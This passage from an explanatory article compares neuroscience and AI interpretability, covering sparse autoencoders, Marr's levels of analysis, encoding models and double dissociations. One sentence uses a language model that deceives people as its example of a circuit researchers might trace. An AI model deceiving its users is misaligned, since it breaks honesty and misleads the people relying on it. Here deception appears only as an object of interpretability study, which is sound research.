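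Recording only some of the cells can make different features look identical. In the example with three features in two units, B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). If an experimenter records only the first unit, B and C both appear as −0.5, and no method can tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder applied to a few hundred cells may therefore merge features that the brain keeps separate, and its reconstruction error would not reveal the merging.

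Another problem is that cells often vary together because the animal has become more alert or started running, and an autoencoder can use some of its features to represent this shared variation. Wang's digital twin avoids part of this problem by taking running and pupil size as inputs, but this works only for states that experimenters have measured.

### What neuroscience offers in return

He and colleagues argue that people who study artificial networks should borrow more from neuroscience, starting with the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. They illustrate the levels with a cash register:

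| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | What does the system do, and why? | It adds prices |
| Algorithm | What representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry this out? | Gears or silicon circuits |

He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and paid too little attention to behaviour. Before tracing the circuit that makes a language model deceive people, for example, researchers should define deception, measure when it occurs and find out which features of a request make it more likely. Otherwise they may find a circuit for something else. But the levels of analysis are not always clearly separate. An image classifier that relies on texture can be described as recognising objects with a texture-based algorithm, or as recognising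 textures rather than objects. He and colleagues accept that both descriptions can be reasonable.

Two of the methods they recommend would help with problems described earlier. One is the encoding model, which neuroscientists often use to predict a system's activity from features researchers already know about. He and colleagues say this is rare in interpretability research, although it can reveal how much is still unexplained. In the two-unit example with an easy and a hard feature, an encoding model built from the easy feature would explain 90% of the variance. Because the network has no noise, the other 10% must reflect something else the network represents. In a brain, part of the unexplained variance is noise, so the method should work better on networks than in neuroscience, where it was invented.

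The other method is the double dissociation. If damage to part A impairs skill X but not skill Y, X may simply be more fragile. That explanation fails if damage to part B impairs Y but not X. Freeman and colleagues showed a single dissociation when they removed the SST features. They would have shown a double dissociation if they had removed the VIP features in a separate test and found that accuracy fell only for VIP cells.

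He and colleagues also warn against taking the comparison too far, since real neurons have a rich chemistry that artificial units lack. Most of the differences make brains harder to study, but the brain's learning rules may be an exception. If they act more locally than backpropagation, they may produce more separate parts with more distinct functions, which would make it easier to assign a function to a part of a brain than to a part of a network.
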